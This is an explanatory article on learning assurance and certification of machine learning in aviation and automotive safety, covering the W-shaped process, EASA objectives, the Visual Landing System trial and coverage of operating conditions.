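# Learning assurance and process-based certification of machine learning in aviation and automotive safety

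## How safety-critical software is certified, and why learned components do not fit

In safety certification, a manufacturer shows that the software in an aircraft or car is safe enough to use, and an authority or assessor accepts this. The authorities that approve civil aircraft, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also examine the evidence for the software on board. Carmakers follow comparable engineering standards with less direct review by an authority. Both industries rely on what aviation calls development assurance, the planned actions that give confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code.

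Machine learning fits this method badly. A training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a set of examples, and no engineer writes the rules the finished model follows. This makes machine learning useful for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but it also makes the model hard to certify. EASA's learning assurance extends development assurance to components trained on data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

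### The V-shaped process

Engineers draw the conventional process as a V. They write requirements down the left side, starting with the whole vehicle and moving to smaller parts, and write code at the bottom. They then test up the right side, starting with the parts and moving to the assembled systems and the whole vehicle, each time against the requirements written at the same level on the left.

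Take a warning that sounds when an aircraft comes in to land with its wheels up. Work begins with a hazard assessment, in which safety engineers ask how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. A warning that stays silent removes a defence against a wheels-up landing, and one that sounds without cause distracts the crew. The severity of the worst outcome sets the rigour of everything that follows. System engineers then write a requirement: the aircraft shall warn the crew when it is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. Software engineers refine their share of it until a programmer needs no further information: set the warning to true when measured height is less than 500 feet and the gear-locked signal is false. The programmer writes one line, in which `&&` means "and" and `!` means "not":

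`if (height_ft < 500 && !gear_locked) warn = true;`

(A real warning has more conditions, for instance to keep it quiet after take-off.)

A reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to the requirement that justifies it and the hazard that led to that requirement. Engineers call this property traceability. Tracing backward matters as much as tracing forward, because code that no requirement justifies should not be in the aircraft.

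On the way back up the V, testers write tests from the requirements and not from the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and a single test at 400 feet with the gear up achieves it here. Decision coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, so the testers add a run at 3,000 feet with the gear locked. If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", both tests still pass, because both halves of the condition are true in the first test and false in the second.

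Modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest grade, catches the mistake. The tests must show that each half of the condition can change the outcome by itself, so testers have to try 400 feet with the gear locked and 3,000 feet with the gear up. The faulty code sounds the warning in both cases, when it should stay silent. Aviation requires this grade only where a software failure could be catastrophic. The next levels down require only decision coverage or statement coverage.

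Coverage also exposes code that should not exist. If someone left in a line written to mute the warning during factory trials, no test written from the requirements would run it, and the coverage report would list it as never run. The team would then have to find out whether it had missed a requirement, missed a test or forgotten to delete the line.

### The standards behind the V

In aviation, ARP4754B covers the upper part of the V, which is the development of aircraft and systems, including the requirements that engineers pass down to software and hardware. SAE International, a standards body for aerospace and automotive engineering, published it in 2023 as *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*. A companion document, ARP4761A, covers safety assessment. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

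Regulators accept these documents as a means of compliance, so an applicant who follows them has satisfied the regulation, even though none of them is law. The Air Current, a trade publication, describes ARP4754 and ARP4761 in those terms. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, treats DO-178C as the classic case. An international committee wrote DO-178C, and the FAA and EASA each adopted it through their own guidance. A shared text of this kind allows the two authorities to recognise each other's approvals.

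The car industry divides its main standards by the cause of the hazard. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug that sends the wrong command to the brakes. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction. For example, every part of an automatic braking system may work to specification, yet the system may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat because the designers did not foresee how poorly the camera would separate the coat from the road. Many failures of learned components are of this second kind. A neural network that fails to detect the pedestrian has made no arithmetical error, so it has no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. Neither standard sets out a full lifecycle for building a trained model, so ISO wrote PAS 8800 to supply one.

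### Where a neural network breaks the chain

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee on machine learning. The committee first published a gap analysis, SAE's AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviewed the existing software, hardware and system standards for compatibility with typical machine learning development. The stated purpose of EUROCAE's twin edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), was to explain how and why engineers could not rely on those standards.

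SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), prepared for an FAA meeting, summarizes the committee's earlier findings. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge written down as requirements, while machine learning starts from data. Engineers design conventional software so that others can read and audit it, but nobody can directly understand the design of a complex trained model. Source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design that training produces does not.

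A runway detector shows what this means in practice. Its top-level requirement can look quite ordinary: find the runway in the camera image, in daylight, from three nautical miles, with a stated accuracy. The code is ordinary too. A common kind of network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and for each neuron *i* the program computes

*yᵢ* = max(0, Σⱼ *wᵢⱼxⱼ* + *bᵢ*),

that is, it multiplies the incoming numbers *xⱼ* by stored weights *wᵢⱼ*, adds them up with a constant *bᵢ*, and replaces a negative result with zero. A few lines in a loop do the whole job. The same lines would serve a network that reads handwriting, because what makes this one a runway detector is the values of the weights, of which there may be millions. No requirement explains why one weight is 0.0312 and not 0.0297. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies and adds correctly and still know nothing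 about whether it will find a runway.

Like traceability, structural coverage fails for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can produce 100% coverage. Covering both sides of the choice at zero takes hardly any more testing, since in one run some neurons will usually fall on each side. The gear warning needed three well-chosen tests for full coverage at the strictest grade, and those tests caught a wrong operator. One photograph of a sunny runway gives full coverage of the detector's code without showing how the detector performs in snow. Cofer (2023) concluded in a set of slides that coverage of a neural network cannot detect insufficient data, or the unintended behaviour and missing requirements that engineers use coverage to find.

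The training data take over part of the role of the requirements. If the examples contain no wet runways at dusk, the effect resembles a missing requirement, but a traceability table will have no empty row where the omission can be seen. The joint committee's concerns, as summarized by Bezzecchi and colleagues, also include the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs to designers and users, and the uncertainty that a model with a statistical error rate passes on to the conventional systems around it.

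Randomness is a less convincing objection. The committee's own web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues reply that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and their argument is stronger for the models that aviation is now considering. Developers freeze the weights before delivery, and a frozen network with a controlled implementation always returns the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that nobody specified how the output should change as the input changes, and a small variation in the image can sometimes change the output greatly.

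Regulators recognise this problem. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

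Much of the V still applies. Engineers can assess hazards at the aircraft level as before, and DO-178C and DO-254 cover the code and chips that run the network. EASA and the joint committee therefore keep the existing V and join a second one to it for data and training, forming a W.

### Process, design and test evidence

Conventional certification combines evidence of three kinds, and the dispute over learned components is largely about what happens when one of them is missing.

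Process evidence consists of records showing that developers carried out and checked the prescribed steps. For the gear warning, these would be the minutes of the requirements review, the version history and the signed test reports. Design evidence comes from examining a component's logic and the reasons it should work. Anyone who reads the line of code above can see, without running it, that the warning will sound at every height below 500 feet when the gear is up. Test evidence comes from observing what a component does on chosen or sampled inputs.

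Testing alone cannot establish that aviation software is safe enough. Authorities want a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 100,000 years of continuous operation. Design evidence makes up for much of what testing cannot show, because it also covers untested inputs. Structural coverage links the two by measuring how much of the program's logic the tests exercise. Process evidence reduces the risk of mistakes by reviewers and testers, but a team can complete every prescribed step and still build the wrong system.

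Most design evidence is unavailable for a neural network. Engineers can inspect the architecture and the code, but they cannot yet tell from the weights how the network will respond to a new image. They can still test it, but without the coverage measure that showed where testing was insufficient. EASA and the joint committee compensate with much more process evidence about data and training, together with statistical testing. EASA's reason is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it.

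According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the committee's draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model installed in the aircraft. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. In effect, it wants certification to rely more on test evidence. If only one of the two authorities accepted the standard, manufacturers would have to certify the same component twice.

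### The regimes and their legal standing

None of the documents written specifically for learned components is yet a binding rule.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | EASA | 6 March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | Latest final issue |
| AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | 3 June 2026 | None (consultation draft) | Comments closed 12 August 2026; no final issue by early December 2026 |
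| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | EASA | 10 November 2025 | None yet (proposed specifications) | Comments closed March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE International | Not yet published | Voluntary; a means of compliance if authorities accept it | Draft in late October 2026; target 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | ISO | December 2024 | Voluntary | Published |
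| UL 4600 | UL Standards & Engagement | First edition April 2020, third edition March 2023 | Voluntary | Published |

As EASA notes, Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements therefore apply to manufacturers through aviation rules that EASA helps to draft, rather than directly.

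EASA is preparing these rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 2 of the Concept Paper as the basis and list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from airworthiness to ground handling. NPA 2025-07 contains only the general part. A second proposal is meant to apply it to the separate fields of aviation. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026, and it was still to come on 10 September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

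The joint committee's standard, ED-324, is also late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE were then aiming to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples before delivery and then leave unchanged, and it will exclude the two most critical levels of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried about this timetable because it wants the standard in time to support RMT.0742. In the meantime, EASA handles applications one by one, writing special conditions for each product from the objectives in its concept papers.

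## The W-shaped learning assurance process, step by step

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and provide sufficient generalisation and robustness.

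Much of this wording comes from development assurance, but learned components have different kinds of errors. The error in the gear warning was a wrong operator in a line of code, whereas an error in a learned component may be a mislabelled image, a kind of weather missing from the data or a training run that stopped too early. Engineers correct these errors by changing the data or the settings and training again, since they cannot find a faulty weight and edit it. The component will still be wrong sometimes, and the phrase about a specified level of performance means that the applicant must state how often. Generalisation means performing adequately on inputs that were absent from the development data. Robustness means coping with adverse conditions such as fog.

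The definition applies to the AI/ML constituent, EASA's term for a bounded group of hardware and software items that contains at least one trained model. The group also includes the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs.

### What the second V adds

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) traces the W-shaped process to a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. In that project, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, worked on the use of neural networks in safety-critical systems. A second joint project, from July 2020 to May 2021, filled in the half of the W that deals with putting a model on board an aircraft.

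The W starts conventionally at the top left, with requirements from the system engineers, and ends conventionally at the top right, with tests against those requirements. The line first falls through data management and learning management to training, the first low point, then rises to a test of the trained model. It falls again to implementation, where engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and rises through a test of the converted model. Components without machine learning follow an ordinary V-shaped process at the same time.

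The process needs the second V because there are two models to verify. Developers train one on large computers, then convert it into an inference model that runs on different hardware in the aircraft. Good results from the trained model do not guarantee good results from the inference model.

EASA sets objectives for each step and suggests ways to meet them, but does not list grounds for rejection. The last column of the table gives grounds inferred from the objectives.

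| Step | Input | Record | What an assessor can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Intended use, safety assessment | Plan for learning assurance | An objective with no proposed means of compliance |
| Requirements | System requirements | Reviewed requirements for function, operating conditions and data | A missing requirement or a wrong range of conditions |
| Data management | Data requirements | Three data sets, with labels and history | Inaccurate labels, or images shared between training and test sets |
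| Learning management | Requirements, data sets | Model architecture, training settings, acceptance levels | A choice without a reason, or a measure without an acceptance level |
| Training | Training and validation sets | Training curves, validation results | Results that a repeat run does not reproduce |
| Learning process verification | Trained model, test set | Test results, final model description | Performance below the requirement, or a test set that developers had already used |
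| Implementation | Final model description | Inference model, list of all changes to the trained model | A change whose effect nobody assessed |
| Inference model verification | Inference model, test set, aircraft hardware | Second set of test results | Unexplained differences from the first set |
| Final check | All earlier records | Confirmation that verification was complete | A requirement or operating condition that no test covers |

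### Plans and requirements for a landing system

In an annex to Issue 2, EASA applied the process to Daedalean's Visual Landing System as a trial, drawing on the 2020 report and a 2022 FAA report about flight tests. This was not a real certification, and EASA did not expect its examples to meet every objective.

The system guides pilots of small aircraft towards hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. A camera on the nose supplies the images, and a neural network locates the runway in them. Conventional software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, sideways and vertically. The pilot sees this guidance on a display and flies the aircraft. Even so, the system can contribute to failures in aviation's "hazardous" category, one grade below catastrophic.

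The process starts with planning. Under objective DA-01, the applicant describes each step of the learning process, explains how it connects with conventional development, and proposes a means of compliance for every objective. The landing project adopted the W-shaped process from the 2020 report as its plan.

The applicant then writes down what the constituent must do, including its safety, security and interface requirements (DA-02). Further objectives cover the conditions in which the constituent must work (DA-03) and the quality of the data (DA-04). Experts review the result for correctness and completeness (DA-07). For the landing system, the conditions are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast.

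The landing project did not complete the rest of this step. EASA notes that the two reports did not explicitly capture and validate a complete set of requirements, including those for data quality, and that this work would be central to a real assessment. The gap affects every later step, because tests based on incomplete requirements are also incomplete.

Derived requirements are those that appear during development and do not trace to any higher-level requirement. Suppose the developers find that the network locates the runway poorly when low sun shines into the camera, so they set an upper limit on image brightness. No system requirement mentioned brightness, but pilots may now lose their guidance on an approach at sunset, and the developers cannot judge whether that is acceptable. DA-08 therefore requires evidence that they passed every derived requirement to the system engineers and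 safety assessors. DA-09 requires evidence that someone validated each one and determined its effect on the safety assessment. Conventional software has derived requirements too, but in a learned component they can also come from the choice of data, the model architecture, the training settings or the conversion for the aircraft's hardware. The annex has no entry for either objective.

### Data and training

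Data management starts from the data quality requirements and the operating conditions. The applicant collects and labels data, prepares them for training, and divides them into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They keep the test set for later verification.

For the landing system, people marked the four corners of the runway in every image. Several independent people took part in the labelling and review, and the project checked samples under ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches. Separate groups created the test set and the other two sets. When dividing the images, they considered which runway and landing each one came from. Otherwise, two nearly identical frames from one approach could end up in different sets, and a network that had memorised the runway would pass the test.

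EASA also asks applicants to trace each data set back to its source through every intermediate change. The landing project recorded how it converted, cropped and adjusted each image and could reproduce each operation. This restores a form of traceability for the images, but not for the weights. It does not establish whether the images cover the operating conditions well enough, and the annex refers to the FAA report for that analysis.

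Before formal training begins, the applicant describes the model's architecture (LM-01) and sets the requirements for training (LM-02). These include the learning algorithm, the starting values of the weights, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and acceptable levels of performance and robustness. The landing project documented its choice of a convolutional network, a common type for images, and the reasons for it. The network also estimates the uncertainty of its output. EASA also requires a generalisation bound at this stage, which limits how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on its training data.

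In LM-02, EASA also excludes online learning, in which a system keeps changing after delivery. The applicant must confirm that the system cannot do this. EASA does not currently accept applications for systems that learn online because its guidance does not cover them. Online learning is also a practical problem because all later evidence concerns one frozen model, and a network that adjusted its weights in flight would soon differ from the one that passed the tests.

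After training, the applicant records how the error fell during the run and how the model performed on the validation set (LM-05). The landing project kept both in a document called a learning accomplishment summary.

LM-07 concerns the choice of model family. A family that is too simple has high bias, meaning that it makes the same mistakes whatever the data, while one that is too flexible has high variance, meaning that its results depend heavily on the particular training examples. The applicant must justify the balance between bias and variance and show that training is reproducible. Convolutional networks have many parameters and tend towards high variance, so the landing project trained its model repeatedly on altered versions of the training set. According to the annex, this was meant to show that the resulting models scored alike and that small changes in the data did not harm performance.

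This is useful evidence about the method, but it cannot reveal an omission common to all versions. If a network is trained ten times without data on wet runways, all ten versions will be untested on them.

### Testing the trained model

In learning process verification, the applicant runs the trained model on the test set (LM-09) and tests it against the requirements (LM-10). The applicant also checks whether the output stays stable when the inputs vary slightly (LM-12) and tests the model under adverse conditions (LM-13). For the adverse conditions, EASA suggests snow, fog, inputs from outside the operating conditions, and adversarial inputs, which testers construct to make the model fail.

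The landing project compared the network's performance on runways in its training data with its performance on other runways. It expressed requirements as limits on the distribution of errors over sequences of images, which suits a system that tracks a runway over time better than a pass-or-fail test of each frame does.

The annex offers less on stability and robustness than EASA asks for. It cites saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and a sensitivity analysis of how the network's errors affect the aircraft's calculated position. Both help engineers understand failures, but neither replaces a set of test cases in adverse conditions.

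If the network fails a test, the developers go back to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case they need a new one. Suppose the network misses runways with worn markings, and the developers add more images of such runways to the training data. If they test again on the same test images, the score will rise partly because they used those images to decide what to fix.

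Choosing the network with the best test result has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at the images. If twenty networks each have a true error rate of 5% and are tested on the same 1,000 images, chance spreads their measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the twenty will have a measured error rate of about 3.7%, and a team that reports this figure understates the true rate by about a quarter.

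Cima and colleagues call the 2020 report's wording on this point "somewhat misleading" and explain that the cycle of training and validation must not involve the test set. They allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control. For a landing system, replacing a used test set requires new flights and new labels, so developers have good reason to find problems on the validation set.

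### From the trained model to the aircraft

Once the trained model passes, the applicant writes a final description of it (LM-15), and implementation begins. Engineers freeze the weights, convert the model into a format the aircraft's computer can run, and develop it into software or hardware under the conventional standards. They must identify every change and assess its effect (IMP-04). If a change affects the model's behaviour, they return to the learning steps.

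The applicant then runs the test set again on the inference model and explains any difference from the earlier results (IMP-08). After testing stability and robustness, the applicant tests the constituent against the requirements, both on its intended hardware and when connected to the sensors and the rest of its subsystem (IMP-11).

The landing project did none of this on production hardware. Because time was short, the flight tests used uncertified commercial equipment, including graphics processors. According to the annex, most of the verification at this stage would be done directly on the inference model in an actual system. The flights therefore provide evidence about a prototype, and the example does not demonstrate most of the second V.

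### The final check and the archive

Because structural coverage fails for neural networks, EASA ends the W with what it calls verification of verification:

- Under DM-08, the applicant looks again at the operating conditions and confirms that all three data sets meet their requirements and that the test set covers those conditions.
- Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that the tests of the trained model were correct and complete, with a justification for every discrepancy.
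- Under IMP-12, the applicant does the same for the finished constituent.

Both LM-16 and IMP-12 call for evaluating performance across all pairs of operating parameters. The landing system's eight parameters form 28 pairs, such as distance and time of day. Evaluating pairs is a workable compromise, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a distant runway at dusk in haze.

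The annex's one persuasive piece of evidence for DM-08 is that nobody had labelled the test set before the test phase began, so the developers could not have measured their models on it earlier. The annex has no entry for LM-16 or IMP-12. EASA nevertheless considered that the objectives for this example "can be fully covered" and identified no need for further risk mitigation. This assessment was a forecast about a complete project, because the landing project had not yet produced the evidence for several of those objectives.

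These records are of little use if nobody can tell which data produced which model, so CM-01 applies configuration management, the control of versions and changes, to the whole process. Conventional projects apply it to source code, documents and tests. Machine learning projects must also apply it to the collected data, the three data sets and the tools that transformed them, because correcting a single label can change every weight in the next training run. The landing project recorded the source and production process of each item, from original images to trained models, with a checksum to detect later changes.

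Good records also reduce the work needed after a change. If an airline wants to use an approved function at another airport, EASA expects new data and verification, but the applicant can normally keep the model architecture and the data quality requirements. If the function moves to a new onboard computer, the data and training evidence remains valid, but the applicant has to revisit the implementation. After any such change, the applicant has to repeat the three final checks.

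### Looking inside the model

EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not give enough insight into the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network. It therefore adds objectives for development explainability, which gives engineers, authorities and accident investigators information about how the model produces its results. Separate objectives cover explanations for pilots.

The applicant first lists who needs explanations (EXP-01) and what for (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant then chooses and documents suitable methods (EXP-03). Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate part of the network. Others, such as saliency maps, explain a single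 output.

The landing project also used saliency maps for this purpose. They can expose a serious fault that an average error rate would not reveal. For example, if a map showed that the network relied on a hangar beside the runway, or on markings found at only one airport, the developers would know that good test results might not carry over to other airports.

The evidence remains much weaker than a code review, because a saliency map covers one image and shows only roughly what mattered in it. EXP-03 also does not specify what level of understanding the applicant must reach. An assessor can object that a method is missing or does not meet the stated need, but EASA describes the available methods as illustrative and expects them to change with research.

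Other objectives in this group apply during operation. The system must indicate its confidence in its output (EXP-04), monitor its own limits and record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). The landing prototype recorded its inputs and outputs in real time, along with the output of other types of sensor for comparison. Such recordings help investigators reconstruct what the network did, but not necessarily why it did so.

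### The industry lifecycle and reinforcement learning

The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, follows a similar plan. As SAE International and EUROCAE presented it in August 2025, the draft switches from conventional system development to a separate process at the boundary of a machine learning constituent. It defines this constituent more flexibly than Issue 2. The constituent can be a group of hardware and software items, as in EASA's version, or only part of one item, such as a small model inside a larger program. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, which EASA covers.

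An earlier comparison, in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022), suggests how much the available guidance differed. The paper described the lifecycle intended as the core of the standard and compared other standards and guidelines, including EASA's paper and UL 4600, with the committee's list of learning assurance objectives. Only three covered more than half of the list. Because the list was the committee's own, a low score may reflect a different purpose as much as a weakness.

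Neither Issue 2 nor the first issue of ED-324 covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A system that learned to fly the landing itself might practise thousands of approaches in a simulator, with a reward for each safe touchdown. Assessors would have no set of images with correct answers to inspect, so they would have to check whether the simulator was realistic, whether the practice scenarios covered the operating conditions, and whether the reward encouraged the behaviour the designers wanted. A reward for touching down quickly, for example, could teach the system to land hard.

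EASA (2026) extends its framework to reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, the W-shaped process remains, but its first V now covers managing scenarios and knowledge as well as data. The draft also allows a constituent to contain a fragment of a component, which brings the draft closer to ED-324.

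Rules and standards for reinforcement learning will take longer. EASA's current rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The joint committee plans to include reinforcement learning in the second issue of ED-324, and EUROCAE lists a preparatory gap analysis with a target date of 30 June 2027.

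## Defining the operating conditions and showing that the data cover them

An engineer can justify the gear warning by pointing to a line of code and its requirement. For a neural network that reports a runway position, learning assurance replaces this traceability with the applicant's declaration of the conditions in which the network works. The justification for a reported position is indirect. It rests on the applicant having tested the network throughout those conditions and on the image having come from within them.

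This is a weaker justification because it relies on the network responding to untested images much as it does to the tested ones around them. It also no longer holds when an input comes from outside the domain. Cima and colleagues say that performance on new data can be guaranteed only if the inputs in operation match the distribution identified during development. Onboard monitors can check part of that match in flight, but the rest depends on how well the developers defined the operating conditions and how well their data cover them.

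### From the operational domain to the operational design domain

EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the set of conditions in which the whole system is designed to function as intended, and the operational design domain (ODD) as a more detailed version of the OD for the AI/ML constituent. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry instead uses "ODD" for the system level.

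Under objective CO-04, the applicant defines the OD as part of the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what scenarios. Under DA-03, the applicant lists the ODD parameters and traces each to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one.

Some ODD parameters have no counterpart in the OD. A pilot would describe an approach by distance, altitude and weather, but a network that works on camera images is also affected by brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Ranges in the ODD can also be narrower or wider than in the OD. If the system may fly in light rain but the network meets its accuracy requirement only in dry air, the developers can exclude rain from the ODD. In exceptional cases they can widen a range, because training slightly beyond a limit may improve performance near it. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of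 another. For example, a sideways deviation that is normal three miles from the runway would be alarming at half a mile.

Narrowing the ODD needs scrutiny because developers can shrink it until the model passes. EASA allows them to stop refining it once the model meets its performance requirements. If they exclude rain, for example, the aircraft will still fly through it, and another function or a pilot procedure has to handle those conditions. Reviewers are supposed to check under DA-07 that the OD, the ODD and the functional requirements remain consistent.

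EASA does not prescribe tools for any of this. Werner and colleagues propose starting with the concept of operations, then defining the OD, breaking down the system's functions, and finally setting out the ODD as a table. They tried this on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precomputed advice, and produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same application had.

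A more detailed list of ODD parameters can still be incomplete. Engineers calculate coverage only over the parameters they listed, so if the expert reviewers miss glare from standing water and the applicant also misses it in the final check of the ODD, the omission will not show up in any later coverage figure.

### What the data quality requirements contain

DA-04 calls for written requirements on all data used for training, testing and verification. EASA starts from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data. The table lists the minimum contents of these requirements, with invented examples for a runway detector.

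| Subject | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | Images show hard-surface runways from the approach path |
| Origin | Each image has a recorded flight, camera and date |
| Annotation | Two people mark the runway corners separately and agree to within three pixels |
| Format, accuracy and resolution | The recorded aircraft position is accurate to two metres |
| Traceability | Engineers can repeat every crop and adjustment from the original image |
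| Protection from corruption | Each file keeps a checksum through storage and transfer |
| Completeness and representativeness | Every pair of conditions has at least 300 test images, and the share of each condition matches traffic records |
| Independence of the data sets | No runway appears in both the training set and the test set |

EASA also wants confidence that the data still apply when the system is in use, since an airport may have changed its lighting after the photographs were taken. It expects stricter requirements for more critical functions. For low-criticality applications, it would tolerate some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets, although elsewhere it says that safety-related applications should have none.

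If the data come from an outside supplier, the applicant may treat a later stage of processing as their origin, but has to explain how the source was managed up to that point. An assessor can check most of these requirements against records. Completeness and representativeness are harder to check, because the assessor has to compare the data with the real world.

### Two properties that pull apart

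A data set is complete if it has enough examples from every part of the ODD. It is representative if conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in operation. EASA describes this as independent sampling according to the right distribution. A data set can have either property without the other.

Suppose that haze near sunset occurs in 1% of approaches, and that a team makes half of its test images hazy sunsets to examine them properly. If the network fails on 20% of these images and 1% of the others, the measured error rate is 10.5%, but the rate in operation would be about 1.2%. The test set covers both conditions, but it is not representative because hazy sunsets are far more common in it than in operation. Suppose another team records 1,000 approaches chosen at random. Its sample is representative, but a condition that occurs once in 5,000 approaches has an 82% chance of being absent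 from it.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, calls this a necessary trade-off, because developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them. For testing, a team can avoid much of the conflict by measuring the error rate in each condition separately and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. In the example, weighting the 20% error rate by 1% and the 1% error rate by 99% again gives a total of about 1.2%. This requires knowing the true frequencies, which the MLEAP report identifies as the underlying difficulty.

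### Counting cells and pairs

One way to assess completeness under DM-07 is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the data points in each combination of ranges, or cell. The landing system in EASA's trial has eight parameters. Dividing each into five ranges gives 5⁸ = 390,625 cells.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in one cell is below 1% takes roughly 300 independent images with no errors. Doing this for every cell would take about 117 million images. The number of cells also depends heavily on how finely the parameters are divided, which EASA leaves to the applicant. Dividing each parameter into ten ranges would give 100 million cells.

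The performance evaluation in LM-16 is far more manageable because it covers only pairs of parameters. Each of the 28 pairs has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 700 combinations in all. Every image counts towards 28 of them, so a well-balanced set of 7,500 images can supply 300 for each combination. If one image per combination were enough, fewer than 50 carefully chosen images would cover all 700, but they would fall in only about one in 8,000 of the cells formed by all eight parameters.

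A test set can cover every pair of conditions and still omit a distant runway at dusk in haze. For example, near runways at dusk in haze, distant runways at dusk in clear air, and distant runways at noon in haze together cover every pair of those three conditions, so a network that fails only when all three combine would pass. Covering every combination of three parameters would include this case, but it would take 7,000 combinations instead of 700, and LM-16 does not require it. DM-08 does require coverage of the whole ODD, but only with "the necessary level of completeness", and EASA does not say what level that is.

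Many cells are also impossible. On a steady approach, for example, distance and glide slope largely determine altitude. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use such dependencies to remove cells, then require at least one data point in each cell that remains. They tried this on VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables gave 55,296,000 cells, which fell to 192,000 when they held the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignored the previous advice.

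Physical limits removed more. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a conflict means a vertical separation below 100 feet. If the aircraft will be closest in *t* minutes, a conflict is possible only when their present height difference is at most

100 + 3,200*t* feet.

Stefani and colleagues excluded cells beyond this limit, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells.

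The existing data set had 1.97 million rows but reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.4%, and 2.6% of the cells on the shorter list. The number of rows alone is poor evidence of coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can use to create new simulated encounters.

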